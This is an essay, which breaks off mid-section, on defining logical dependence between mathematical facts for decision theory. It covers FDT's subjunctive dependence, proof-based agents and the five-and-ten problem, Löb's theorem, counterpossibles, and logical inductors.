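# Defining logical dependence between mathematical statements for decision theory

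## What does it mean for one mathematical fact to depend on another, and why does a decision need to know?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. Most decision theories agree that the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Several theories from the past two decades hold that the agent should think of itself as running a decision procedure and ask how the world would differ depending on what that procedure outputs. If the agent is a computer program, its output is a mathematical fact, so the agent must ask which other facts depend on that one.

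A logical fact is a true mathematical or logical statement, including a statement about what a given program outputs. One logical fact depends on another when the second bears on the first in a way that matters for a decision. This relation is hard to define because logical facts never vary. We can check whether wet pavements go with rain because pavements are wet on some days and dry on others. But the sum of 6288 and 1048 is always 7336, so we can't observe what else changes when the sum is different.

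### A program in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a computer program, the agent, must choose once between cooperating and defecting, and a second program faces the same choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. The programs cannot communicate, and the agent's only goal is to maximize its own earnings.

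The agent is deterministic, so its code and input fix its output. Whether it cooperates is therefore a mathematical fact, settled before it runs. The agent does not know the answer yet, because deciding consists of working it out. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a reasoner who knows the laws of logic and a program's source code but still does not know what the program outputs.

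Let p be the chance that the other player chooses as the agent does. Then the two options are worth:

- cooperate: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- defect: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperation is better when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, that is, when p exceeds 5/7 (about 0.71). At p = 0.75 the agent should cooperate (2.25 against 2), and at p = 0.70 it should defect (2.1 against 2.2). So knowing only that the two programs are "related" is not enough for the agent to choose.

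The threshold depends on the payoffs. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other player receives nothing. The same calculation then gives a threshold of 0.5005, so it is enough for a match to be slightly more likely than not. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use (2, 1, 3 and 0), the threshold is 0.75.

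Using a single p also assumes that a match is equally likely whichever way the agent chooses. Without that assumption, the agent needs two numbers: c, the chance that the other program cooperates if the agent cooperates, and d, the chance that it cooperates if the agent defects. The expected payoff is 3c for cooperating and 1 + 4d for defecting. If c = 1 and d = 0.6, the programs match 70% of the time, averaged over the agent's two options, and defecting is better, 3.4 to 3. If c = 0.4 and d = 0, the average is again 70%, but cooperating is better, 1.2 to 1. If the other program always cooperates, an agent that in fact cooperates matches it every time, but would still earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting. The agent therefore needs to compare c with d to see how much the other program's choice would change with its own.

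### Where the theories get their probabilities

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The agent's act has no effect on the other program, so CDT treats that program's chance of cooperating as a fixed number q. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q for every value of q. This holds even against an exact copy of the agent, so two copies that follow CDT earn 1 each. Many philosophers accept that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses a pair of psychological twins in this game and calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is good news about what the twin will do but does not cause the twin to do it.

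Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome when the act itself is taken as evidence. An agent that knows it is facing its copy treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of the copy's choice, so c = 1 and d = 0. It therefore cooperates and gets a payoff of 3.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) recommends that an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed. FDT also recommends cooperating with the copy, but for different reasons. The difference is easiest to see in causal graphs.

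A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines the arrows exactly. Every variable has an equation, which may include a random term for whatever the model leaves out, and an arrow runs from X to Y when X appears in the equation for Y. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and recomputes everything downstream. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an intervention made every agent do a.

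His running example is the smoking lesion problem. A genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself, in the usual version, is harmless. The graph has arrows from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, but none between smoking and cancer. Smoking is still evidence of cancer, since smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so someone following the plain form of EDT would not smoke. Intervening on smoking doesn't change whether a person has the lesion, so someone who enjoys smoking and follows CDT would smoke. The graph also encodes a conditional independence, which means that two variables carry no information about each other once a third is known. Among people with the lesion, for example, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers.

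FDT gives the same answer as CDT in the lesion problem and the same answer as EDT in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Its graph contains a node for the output of the agent's decision function. In the prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from that node to the agent's act and to the copy's act, so setting the node changes both. In the lesion problem, no arrow runs from the node to cancer, because a growing tumour doesn't compute the agent's decision. The lesion problem is weaker evidence against EDT than it may seem. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call it "badly confused", because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. But it does show that FDT has to distinguish correlations that come from computing the agent's decision function from those that don't.

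In Sjölander's models, the variables vary because the random terms differ from one agent to the next, and the objective probabilities describe that variation. But a node for the output of a fixed program on a fixed input has no random term. Any probabilities assigned to it must come from someone's logical uncertainty; otherwise, the dependence has to come from something other than probability.

Interventions are also harder to interpret. Sjölander's framework includes the principle of consistency, which means that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. This principle carries over to logical facts, but it covers only the option the agent actually takes. To evaluate the other option, the agent needs a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if a logical fact were different, for example if the agent's own program gave an output that it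 does not give. That supposition contradicts mathematics, and anything follows from a contradiction, so agents that handle it by searching for proofs can go badly wrong.

### Subjunctive dependence

FDT relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Their main example is a pair of calculators computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other will show it too. The calculators may differ in design and need not share a history. For example, two species on opposite sides of the universe could each have built one.

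Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink.

These examples make the intended relation fairly clear, but they don't define it. The scribe and pink calculator examples both rely on judgements about what *would* have happened. Those judgements are easy to make about colours and displays, which could have been different, but for the output of a function they are what needs explaining.

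"Computing the same function" is also all or nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow dependence to weaken when a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, which they compare to a cosmic ray striking one of the calculators, but that covers only noise in computing a shared function. If someone edits a few lines of the agent's code, the result is a different function that gives the same answer on many inputs, and the definition doesn't specify how strongly that function's output depends on the agent's.

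The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has objected that the theory does not say how to compute probabilities under an impossible supposition, and has asked why the agent should have to suppose a mathematical falsehood at all. The agent could instead ask "What if I used a different decision function?", which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this variant because a predictor predicts the function the agent really uses. To make the prediction match the act, the agent would have to imagine every predictor treating the agent's real function as if it behaved like the substitute, which is the impossible supposition again. This reply seems right, but it addresses only one alternative.

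They are more optimistic about the impossible supposition itself. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of such judgements, mostly about how predictions of its action would change. This is some evidence that workable heuristics exist, but weaker evidence that a definition does. The analogy is also loose, because mathematicians do not know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, whereas an agent may know what it is going to do.

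For the formal theory, Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities in the scenario where that sentence is true. They do not know how to define one, so they assume the answer instead. FDT takes as input a graph G that already records how changing one logical variable affects the others, along with the agent's probabilities P and its observations x. It then picks the action a that maximises

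E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where V is utility and "do" marks an intervention on the node for the function's output. CDT takes its causal graph as an input too, but there the assumption costs less, because Judea Pearl and others have worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has an equivalent method for the rest of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and they are not certain that Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution.

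Soares and Fallenstein had already described the problems such a method would have to handle. Copies of an algorithm are hard to find if one is written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. Finding every copy would still not be enough, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, depending on a random variable. In the correct graph, that opponent's action has two parents, the agent's algorithm and the random variable. Other programs may correlate with the agent without referring to it, and it is unclear how the graph should represent them.

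Later work has not supplied the missing definition. Levinstein and Soares note in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of functional decision theory will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which builds agents that predict a world containing themselves, avoids logical counterfactuals because they are "not yet mathematically well-defined".

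### Five opponents

A definition of logical dependence can look reasonable in general and fail on particular programs. Five opponents in the prisoner's dilemma cover most of the ways it can fail.

| Opponent | What it does | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | runs the agent's code on the same input | 3 | 1 |
| Near copy | runs an edited version that gives the agent's answer in 90% of such games | 2.7 | 1.4 |
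| Opposite program | runs the agent's code and reverses the answer | 0 | 5 |
| Coincidental match | computes a remote digit of π, cooperates if it is even, and happens to give the agent's answer | 3q | 1 + 4q |
| Unrelated program | computes something else again, with no known match | 3q | 1 + 4q |

If these values are right, the agent should cooperate with the exact copy and the near copy and defect against the rest. The graph is easy to draw for the exact copy and the opposite program because each contains the agent's code.

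The near copy is a harder case. Like the agent, it is deterministic, so in this game it either matches the agent or does not, and the 90% cannot be a chance like that of a coin landing heads. It might be a frequency over many similar games, or the degree of belief of someone who has not run either program. Each reading requires further choices, such as which games count as similar or whose beliefs matter, and these choices can change the agent's decision. A near copy that matches the agent in 90% of all games might match it in only 60% of games against a related program, which is below the threshold.

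The coincidental match is the logical counterpart of the pink calculators. No digit of π would have been different if the agent had defected, so q stays the same and defecting gives the higher payoff. An EDT agent that has learned only that the two outputs agree would instead set c = 1 and d = 0 and cooperate, just as it does with a copy. A long run of agreement would complicate the case further, because it would be a reason to suspect that the two programs share something.

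### Six tests for a definition

The five opponents, together with the gaps in subjunctive dependence, suggest six things to ask of any proposed definition.

1. It should give degrees. The agent has to know which side of 5/7 it is on, or of whatever threshold its payoffs set.

2. It should give a sign. The opposite program's output depends on the agent's as tightly as the copy's does. If a measure records only the strength of the tie, the agent will treat the two alike, cooperate with both, and earn 0 from the opposite program where it could have had 5.

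3. It should give a direction. In Newcomb's problem a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she has predicted that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second one containing $1,000. According to the essay *Operationalizing FDT*, the logical fact that the agent's algorithm takes one box causes the fact that the money is there, and not the other way round. An agent whose dependence relation has no direction may go wrong about its own reasoning too. Suppose its code adds two numbers on the way to a decision. When it imagines deciding otherwise, it should not conclude that the numbers would have had a different sum.

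4. It should work when the facts are already known. Someone may have run the copy and announced the result, or the agent may have proved what it will do. A statement with probability 1 is statistically independent of every other statement, so a definition in terms of the agent's current probabilities would find that the tie between agent and copy had vanished. Nothing about the two programs has changed.

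5. A reasoner with limited computation should be able to use it. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. An ideal definition may ignore this, but an agent needs an approximation that it can finish before the choice is due and that does not begin by computing the agent's own output.

6. It should lead to defensible verdicts in decision problems. This is the most contested test, since defenders of CDT think that defecting against one's copy is correct. Sjölander complains, with some justice, that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without saying what performing well means. *Operationalizing FDT* sets a stricter standard, that a theory should give the right answer for the right reason. That matters here because anyone who draws the dependence graph by hand can obtain whichever verdict they like. A good verdict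 supports a definition only if the definition fixed the graph before anyone looked at the payoffs.

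## Why is provability not enough?

Material implication, the simplest candidate from logic for a definition of dependence, connects statements that have nothing to do with each other. Under material implication, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Any two true statements therefore imply each other, and a false statement implies everything. For example, if some remote digit of π is even, then that fact implies that 6288 + 1048 = 7336, and the equation implies the fact about π.

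An agent that trusted true implications could choose very badly. A reader's comment on programmer Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) gives an example. The agent would get 1000 for taking action 1 and 5 for taking action 2. It relies on a source of mathematical advice that gives two claims a probability close to 1: "if you take action 1, you get 1" and "if you take action 2, you get 5". So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both claims turn out to be true, the first because the agent never takes action 1 and an implication with a false premise is true.

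A stricter candidate is provable implication, where B depends on A if a formal system proves "if A, then B". The system is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to reason about computer programs. But provable implication has the same defect once the facts themselves are provable. When a program halts, the record of its steps amounts to a proof of its output. If the agent's program cooperates, PA proves that it does, and so PA also proves "if the agent defects, it earns a billion". Provable implication can guide only an agent that has not yet found such proofs.

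### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev's post describes a deterministic agent that makes use of this gap. The agent has the source code of the world, which contains the agent and returns a utility, and it also has its own source code. It then does the following:

1. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if I output a, the utility is u".
2. It picks out the proved statement with the highest u.
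3. It outputs the a in that statement.

Suppose the world program is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. It runs the agent's code twice and computes the utility from the two answers. Both answers come from the same code, so there are short proofs of "if I cooperate, the utility is 3" and "if I defect, the utility is 1", and the agent cooperates.

Slepnev argues that the false premise in one of those two statements does no harm, even though anything follows from a falsehood. Suppose the search also found a proof of "if I defect, the utility is 5". Defecting cannot yield both 1 and 5, so the agent could prove that it does not defect. It could then prove that defecting yields a billion, and it would defect to get the billion. PA would have proved something false about the agent. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the extra proof does not exist. *Controlling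 Constant Programs*, a companion post, explains that each option looks to the agent like a consistent possible world, because the agent cannot prove which of its options are impossible.

The argument assumes that the agent searches long enough to prove that an action yields the billion, and that it chooses the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The argument does not apply to an agent that stops at the first proof it finds about each action.

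Soares and Fallenstein give a cleaner version, which they call proof-based UDT. UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose the policy that looked best before it made its observations. The agent evaluates each policy by supposing that its own algorithm outputs it. In a single choice with nothing to observe, a policy is just an action. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it checks whether PA proves that some policy leads there, and it returns the first such policy it finds. This requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, and so whether a search for a proof would succeed. They accept this because they want to define the best policy, and the definition doesn't have to be a practical method.

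Against an exact copy, the algorithm finds no proof that either option yields 5, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 3, and cooperates. Against the program that reverses the agent's answer, defecting provably yields 5, so the algorithm defects. Against the program that computes a digit of π, PA can prove what the digit is, and defecting yields more whether it is odd or even. FDT needs a graph as an input, so the algorithm has a real advantage in not needing anyone to draw one or point out the copies. If an opponent runs the agent's algorithm in obscure code and PA can prove that it does, the search covers that proof too.

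If PA proves nothing about how the edited near copy's answer relates to the agent's, the algorithm tries every outcome without success and returns the first policy in its list. It does not take into account a 90% chance that the two answers match.

### The five-and-ten problem

A more serious problem appears in a much easier decision, where an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents the problem with two short programs, one for the world and one for the agent. The world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

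Let S be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". S has a proof, although it ought not to. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. A consistent system can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for the statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because a reasonable system seems like it should accept that claim about every statement.

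The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent searches long enough to find it.
2. In S, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent's code makes it take 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the half of S about taking 5 is true.
4. The agent does not take 10, so the half of S about taking 10 is true as well, like any implication with a false premise.
5. All of this reasoning uses only the code of the two programs and elementary logic, so the formal system can carry it out. The system therefore proves "if S has a proof, then S is true".
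6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

The argument is weakest on the length of the search, because Löb's original theorem concerns proofs of any length and an agent with a deadline can find only short ones. Giving the agent a longer search is not enough to fix this, because the limit is part of the agent's code, so changing it also changes S. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources, which is what the argument needs.

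S is true because the agent takes 5. "If the agent takes 10, it gets 10" is also true and is easy to prove from the world's code. The agent acts on the wrong implication, S, and thinking longer would not help because there is no mistake in the mathematics to find.

The same kind of loop can also produce good results. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays itself, both copies cooperate, although mutual defection also looks consistent. This is because a proof that FairBot cooperates would make it cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a version with a limit on proof length and check their results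 in Lean, software that verifies proofs mechanically. Their program cooperates with its copy once the limit is large enough. So an agent that avoids the five-and-ten problem by distrusting Löbian proofs in general also gives up this kind of cooperation.

### How contrived is the example?

*Embedded Agency* concedes that it cheats slightly by having its agent treat the two options differently. The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both actions yield and take the action with the higher proven payoff. Which proof it finds first depends on the order of its search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the proof of the actual payoffs is very short.

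That safety is fragile. Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, gives an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks it and acts on it if it is valid. He uses Löb's theorem to write a proof-supplying program that makes the agent take the 5, even though the proof is valid and the agent checks it correctly. Slepnev notes that this can also happen by accident. If the world runs a long calculation before paying out the 10, the non-spurious proof has to include the steps of that calculation and becomes longer, while the spurious proof skips them and stays about the same length. An agent that looks at short proofs first may then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead, taking the 5 would be correct, but the agent might do so because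 of the spurious proof.

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein attributes the problem to comparing actions. An agent that only wants to get at least $7 can act once it has proved that some action achieves this. It relies on one implication and makes the premise true by acting, so the implication cannot be true merely because its premise is false. An agent that wants the most money also relies on an implication about an action it will not take, and that implication can be true merely because its premise is false. Settling for "good enough" avoids the problem but gives up on finding the best option, since an agent that wants at least $4 could still take the $5. Fallenstein also shows that the problem returns for a more realistic agent that abandons a default action only for something provably better. If the default is to take the $10, the agent can prove that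 the default yields $1 and take the $5 instead, which makes the statement it proved about the default vacuously true.

### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known fix came from Vladimir Nesov, and Slepnev published it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action. Otherwise, it finds a provable utility for each action and takes the action with the highest utility. People call the added rule "playing chicken with the universe" because the agent threatens to falsify any proof that it will not take an action.

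In the five-and-ten problem, the world's code yields a proof of "if the agent takes 10, it gets 10". A proof of S would add "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". Together these would prove that the agent does not take 10, and the agent would respond by taking 10. A sound system cannot prove a falsehood, so it cannot prove S. The Löbian derivation fails at the step where a proof of S makes the agent take 5. Slepnev shows in the same way that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where each action has exactly one provable payoff. He adds that the proof also works for the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

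Benson-Tilsen (2014) found in *UDT with Known Search Order* that something like this rule is unavoidable for one class of agents. These agents have a halting oracle. For each action, they try the possible utilities in a fixed order that they know, and record the first one that the action provably yields. Suppose an agent tries 5 first for taking the $5 and 0 first for taking the $10. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, PA would also prove that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent would then record 5 for taking the $5 and 0 for taking the $10, so it would leave the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent leaves the $10.

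Now suppose the agent tries the highest possible utility first for every action. If it proved that it leaves the $10, it would record the highest utility for taking the $10 and then take it, so the loop never starts. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for these agents, only an order of this kind guarantees the best available action whatever the true payoffs are. This order has the same effect as playing chicken. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm works through the outcomes from best to worst, so an agent that applies it to itself gets the same protection.

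The rule prevents the agent from predicting its own choice in its own formal system. Benson-Tilsen regards this as deliberate self-sabotage, and doubts whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. The rule also makes the agent's comparisons depend on which system it uses. Someone who accepts that PA is sound can prove that the agent takes the $10. Taking the $5 is then impossible again, so "if the agent takes the $5, it gets a billion" becomes provable. This definition of dependence therefore fails for anyone who knows the agent's choice, though it ought to work for them too.

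Its picture of the rejected option is also peculiar. The agent's code makes it take the $5 only if the rule fires, which happens only if PA has proved that the agent will not take the $5. So if the agent takes the $5, PA has proved something false. This is harmless in the five-and-ten problem because the world pays $5 regardless. But a world that punished the agent for acting when PA proves something false could mislead it badly, which is roughly what happens in Troll Bridge, a problem that belongs with the probabilistic theories.

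The rule also doesn't help an agent reason about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA easily proves that the program does not output Medium, so it also proves that if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3. Proof-based UDT may therefore report Medium as the program's best option. An agent that plays chicken prevents such proofs about itself, but it can't make another program do the same. Slepnev had already warned in a 2010 post that an agent would "fail miserably" if it reasoned about other agents in this way. In the comments on his 2011 post, he judged games between different algorithms moderately difficult and said that he had no idea how to approach games with unequal payoffs.

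None of this separates the implications that an agent should act on from those that are true only because their premise is false. Slepnev called the first kind "serious" and the second "silly", and wrote that nobody could say exactly how they differed. Readers suggested comparing the lengths of the shortest proofs, but he replied that he could defeat such a criterion by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. Playing chicken prevents the agent from proving the silly implications about itself, but provides no account of what makes them silly.

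### Impossible suppositions in philosophy

Philosophers have argued about the same difficulty with counterfactuals in ordinary language. They call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and logical counterfactuals are one kind. The standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, checks whether the rest of a counterfactual is true in the relevant possible worlds where the "if" part is true. A counterpossible has no such worlds, so on this account every counterpossible is vacuously true.

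Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends the orthodox view. One of his arguments assumes only that if A cannot be true without B, then B would be true if A were. When A is impossible, it cannot be true without B, whatever B is, so every B would be true if A were.

The usual objection is an example from Daniel Nolan. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems plainly false that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Nolan, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, and Boris Kment all reject the orthodox view by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. In the relevant impossible worlds, Hobbes squares the circle and the children do not care, so the conditional is false.

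Williamson replies that the intuition comes from a usually reliable rule of thumb for judging counterfactuals, which fails here. He also denies that orthodoxy makes counterpossibles trivial. In his view, "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing it, because nobody could have known it before the theorem had a proof.

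The dispute matters for an agent only if the options it doesn't take are impossible. In causal decision theory they are possible, since a cosmic ray could make a machine defect when its program says to cooperate, so "if this machine defected" describes a possible event. Functional decision theory supposes that the program itself has a different output, which is impossible. This is still impossible when the agent doesn't know its output, because the relevant kind of possibility doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

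If orthodoxy is right, then for an agent whose program cooperates with its copy, "If my program defected, I would earn 1" and "If my program defected, I would earn 5" are both true. The agent therefore cannot rank its options by which counterfactuals are true. It could still rank them by which counterfactuals it is in a position to know, and proof-based UDT does something close to this. All the implications about the rejected option are true, but the agent acts only on those it can prove. The theory is thus compatible with Williamson's view, but its choices depend on the limits of a formal system, which is the source of the oddities above.

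Impossible worlds would allow "I would earn 5" to be false, as the agent wants, but whether it is false depends on which impossible worlds are relevant, those where the copy also defects or those where it still cooperates. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the copy's output depends on the agent's. Giving up orthodoxy may make this harder, because orthodoxy lets necessarily equivalent statements replace each other in a counterfactual. "My program defects" and "my exact copy's program defects" are necessarily equivalent, so this principle guarantees that the copy would defect if the agent did. Philosophers who use impossible worlds can deny the principle, but then they need another reason why the copy would follow the agent. Impossible worlds are useful for stating the problem, but using them to solve it would first require a definition of logical dependence.

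### Confidence without proof

Even a perfect account of provable dependence would leave out most of the evidence available to a real agent. Mathematicians routinely rely on claims they cannot prove. Few number theorists seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem in the decades before Wiles proved it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, still has no proof, but computers have checked it for every even number up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and most mathematicians believe it. This confidence could be misplaced, but people can give reasons for it, and others can judge how good those reasons are.

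An agent facing a near copy is in the same position. Suppose it has found that it and the edited program gave the same answer in 900 of 1,000 similar games. It has no proof about the present game and might not have time to find one. If it treats 90% as the chance of a match, it should cooperate. An agent that acts only on proofs ignores the 900 matches and falls back on its default, which may well be to defect. Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that if an agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs can choose well only by severely limiting its self-knowledge, that is a reason to study logical uncertainty.

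## Can probability define dependence between facts that are already settled?

The near copy's 900 matches are evidence about the next game, even though nothing about that game is random. Probability can describe such evidence if it measures a reasoner's uncertainty about what it has not yet worked out. On this view, one logical fact depends on another if learning the second would change the reasoner's probability for the first.

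### Learning from a finished computation

*Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT, 2016) turned this idea into a definition. It starts with a predictor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the possible outputs of computations. The predictor has a knowledge base K, which lists some computations with their outputs. Suppose X and Y are computations outside K, and X in fact outputs x. Then X is informative about Y to the extent that adding "X = x" to K changes the predictor's probabilities for Y from P(Y | K) to P(Y | K ∪ {X = x}).

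TsviBT offers several ways to measure the change:

- the change in entropy, which is how spread out the probabilities are
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cost of using one set of probabilities when the other is right
- the total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event
- the change in the probability of Y's true output
- the average change in one of these quantities over all the outputs X might have, weighted by how likely the predictor thinks each one is

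The last of these measures how much one could reasonably expect to learn about Y from X before running X.

Suppose the predictor gives the agent's near copy a 50% chance of cooperating, and 90% once it learns that the agent cooperates. The entropy of the copy's output falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.4. A program that gives the opposite of the agent's answer 90% of the time has the same scores, because its chance of cooperating falls from 50% to 10%. The probability of the true output can also rise from 50% to 90% in both cases. These measures therefore show how strong the dependence is, but not whether the program tends to match the agent or do the opposite.

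The agent can recover the sign by using the predictor's probabilities directly. It needs c, the other program's chance of cooperating after "the agent cooperates" is added to K, and d, the same chance after "the agent defects" is added to K. However, one of these statements is false, and the definition covers only true ones. TsviBT warns that a predictor given a false output for X might not adjust its probabilities for Y to match, and might instead treat X as behaving strangely and no longer related to Y. The definition therefore still needs logical counterfactuals, which the predictor must supply.

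### The XOR example

Logical information also differs from ordinary information, which Claude Shannon defined in terms of random variables. TsviBT illustrates this with two difficult, unrelated computations, X and Y, that each output 0 or 1. A third computation, Z, runs both and outputs their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they match. The predictor initially assigns each of the three a 50% probability of outputting 1.

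Learning that Y = 1 should leave X at 50%, because the two are unrelated. If X and Y were independent fair coins, learning Y would leave Z at 50% too, so in Shannon's sense Y alone carries no information about Z. But the predictor has limited time, which it must divide between X and Y to predict Z. Given Y, it can use all of that time on X, and so it might give Z's true value a probability of, say, 80%. This assumes that the predictor gets more time for a computation with more code.

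TsviBT counts this as an advantage, since Y does help to predict Z. For a decision, though, the source of that help matters. Let 1 mean cooperate, let Y be the agent's output and let Z be its opponent's. The opponent reverses the agent's output if X is 1 and copies it if X is 0. While the predictor gives a 50% probability that X is 1, c and d are both 0.5, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3. If X is in fact 1 and the predictor raises that probability to 80%, then c is 0.2 and d is 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting 4.2. The extra confidence comes from the time spent on X. An agent that had given the predictor more time from the start would have the same estimates without knowing its own output. The measure therefore mixes how the opponent's output varies with the agent's and how much work knowing the agent's output saves.

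### A market in mathematical statements

All of this assumes a good predictor. The best-developed candidate is the logical inductor, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines by analogy with a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the inductor's probability for the statement that day. A slow deductive process publishes more theorems each day.

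A trader is a strategy for choosing how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. Its holdings have a range of plausible values, one for each way of assigning truth and falsehood that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, those values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it, where "efficient" means that the trader's strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

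For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day makes 50 cents on each one after the proof appears, and never risks more than a fixed sum. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If a theorem shows that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, buying one of each costs 50 cents and pays at least $1.

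Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and give an algorithm for one. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders, each on a budget, into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must be a continuous function of the prices.

The same condition deals with self-reference, which matters because the agent's choice will depend on the prices. An example is the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders buy it. Otherwise, it is false and they sell it. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents.

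Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the rule against exploitation. Prices converge, and their limits form a consistent probability distribution. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if finding its proof would take far longer than n days. If no efficient method can predict certain digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Prices also come to reflect logical relations between statements, such as that exactly one of three outputs must occur, well before anyone can compute which one does.

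### Reading dependence from an early day

These results offer a way to define c and d. Imagine a long series of games in which both programs take so long to run that nobody can know their outputs for game n by day n. On that day, the conditional probabilities are ratios of prices:

- c = price of "both cooperate" ÷ price of "the agent cooperates"
- d = price of "the agent defects and the other cooperates" ÷ price of "the agent defects"

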